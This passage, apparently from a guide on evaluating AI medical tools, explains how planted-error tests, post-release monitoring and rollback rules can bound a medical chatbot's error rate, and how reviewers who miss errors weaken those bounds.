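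A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the material they check. If they catch all 30 of 30 planted errors, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 10% for their miss rate. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, and someone has to remove any that reviewers miss before they reach a patient. Reviewers are likely to do better with a narrow task, such as comparing a dose with the one in the cited document, than with a general request to approve the report.

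### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can cover far more cases than any test before release. A 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum of 950 FDA-authorised, AI-enabled medical devices found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Monitoring therefore finds faults, often quickly, but only after doctors have begun to use the device. Few if any of these devices used language models, whose errors may be harder to notice than a software fault.

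Monitoring can establish less when reviewers miss errors. If reviewers who catch a fraction *c* of errors check *n* random outputs and find none, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/(*cn*), compared with 3/*n* if they caught every error. With reviewers who catch a third of errors, the company would have to check about 9,000 outputs to get the limit below 1 in 1,000.

Checking random conversations with the medical chatbot would be slow, because only 1 in 100 is an emergency. The company would learn more by finding users who went to hospital within a few days of being told not to worry, then having doctors read those conversations. This would require the users' consent and access to hospital records, and it would miss anyone who never reached a hospital, including people who died at home.

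Monitoring also needs a rule for when to act. Suppose the chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, 1,000 of them emergencies. At the target rate of 1 in 1,000, it would miss about one emergency a month. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 100, it would miss about ten. Suppose also that the company had agreed beforehand to return to the previous version after five confirmed misses in a month. It would very probably do so if it found every miss, but if it found only a third of them, it would usually see three or four and leave the update in place.
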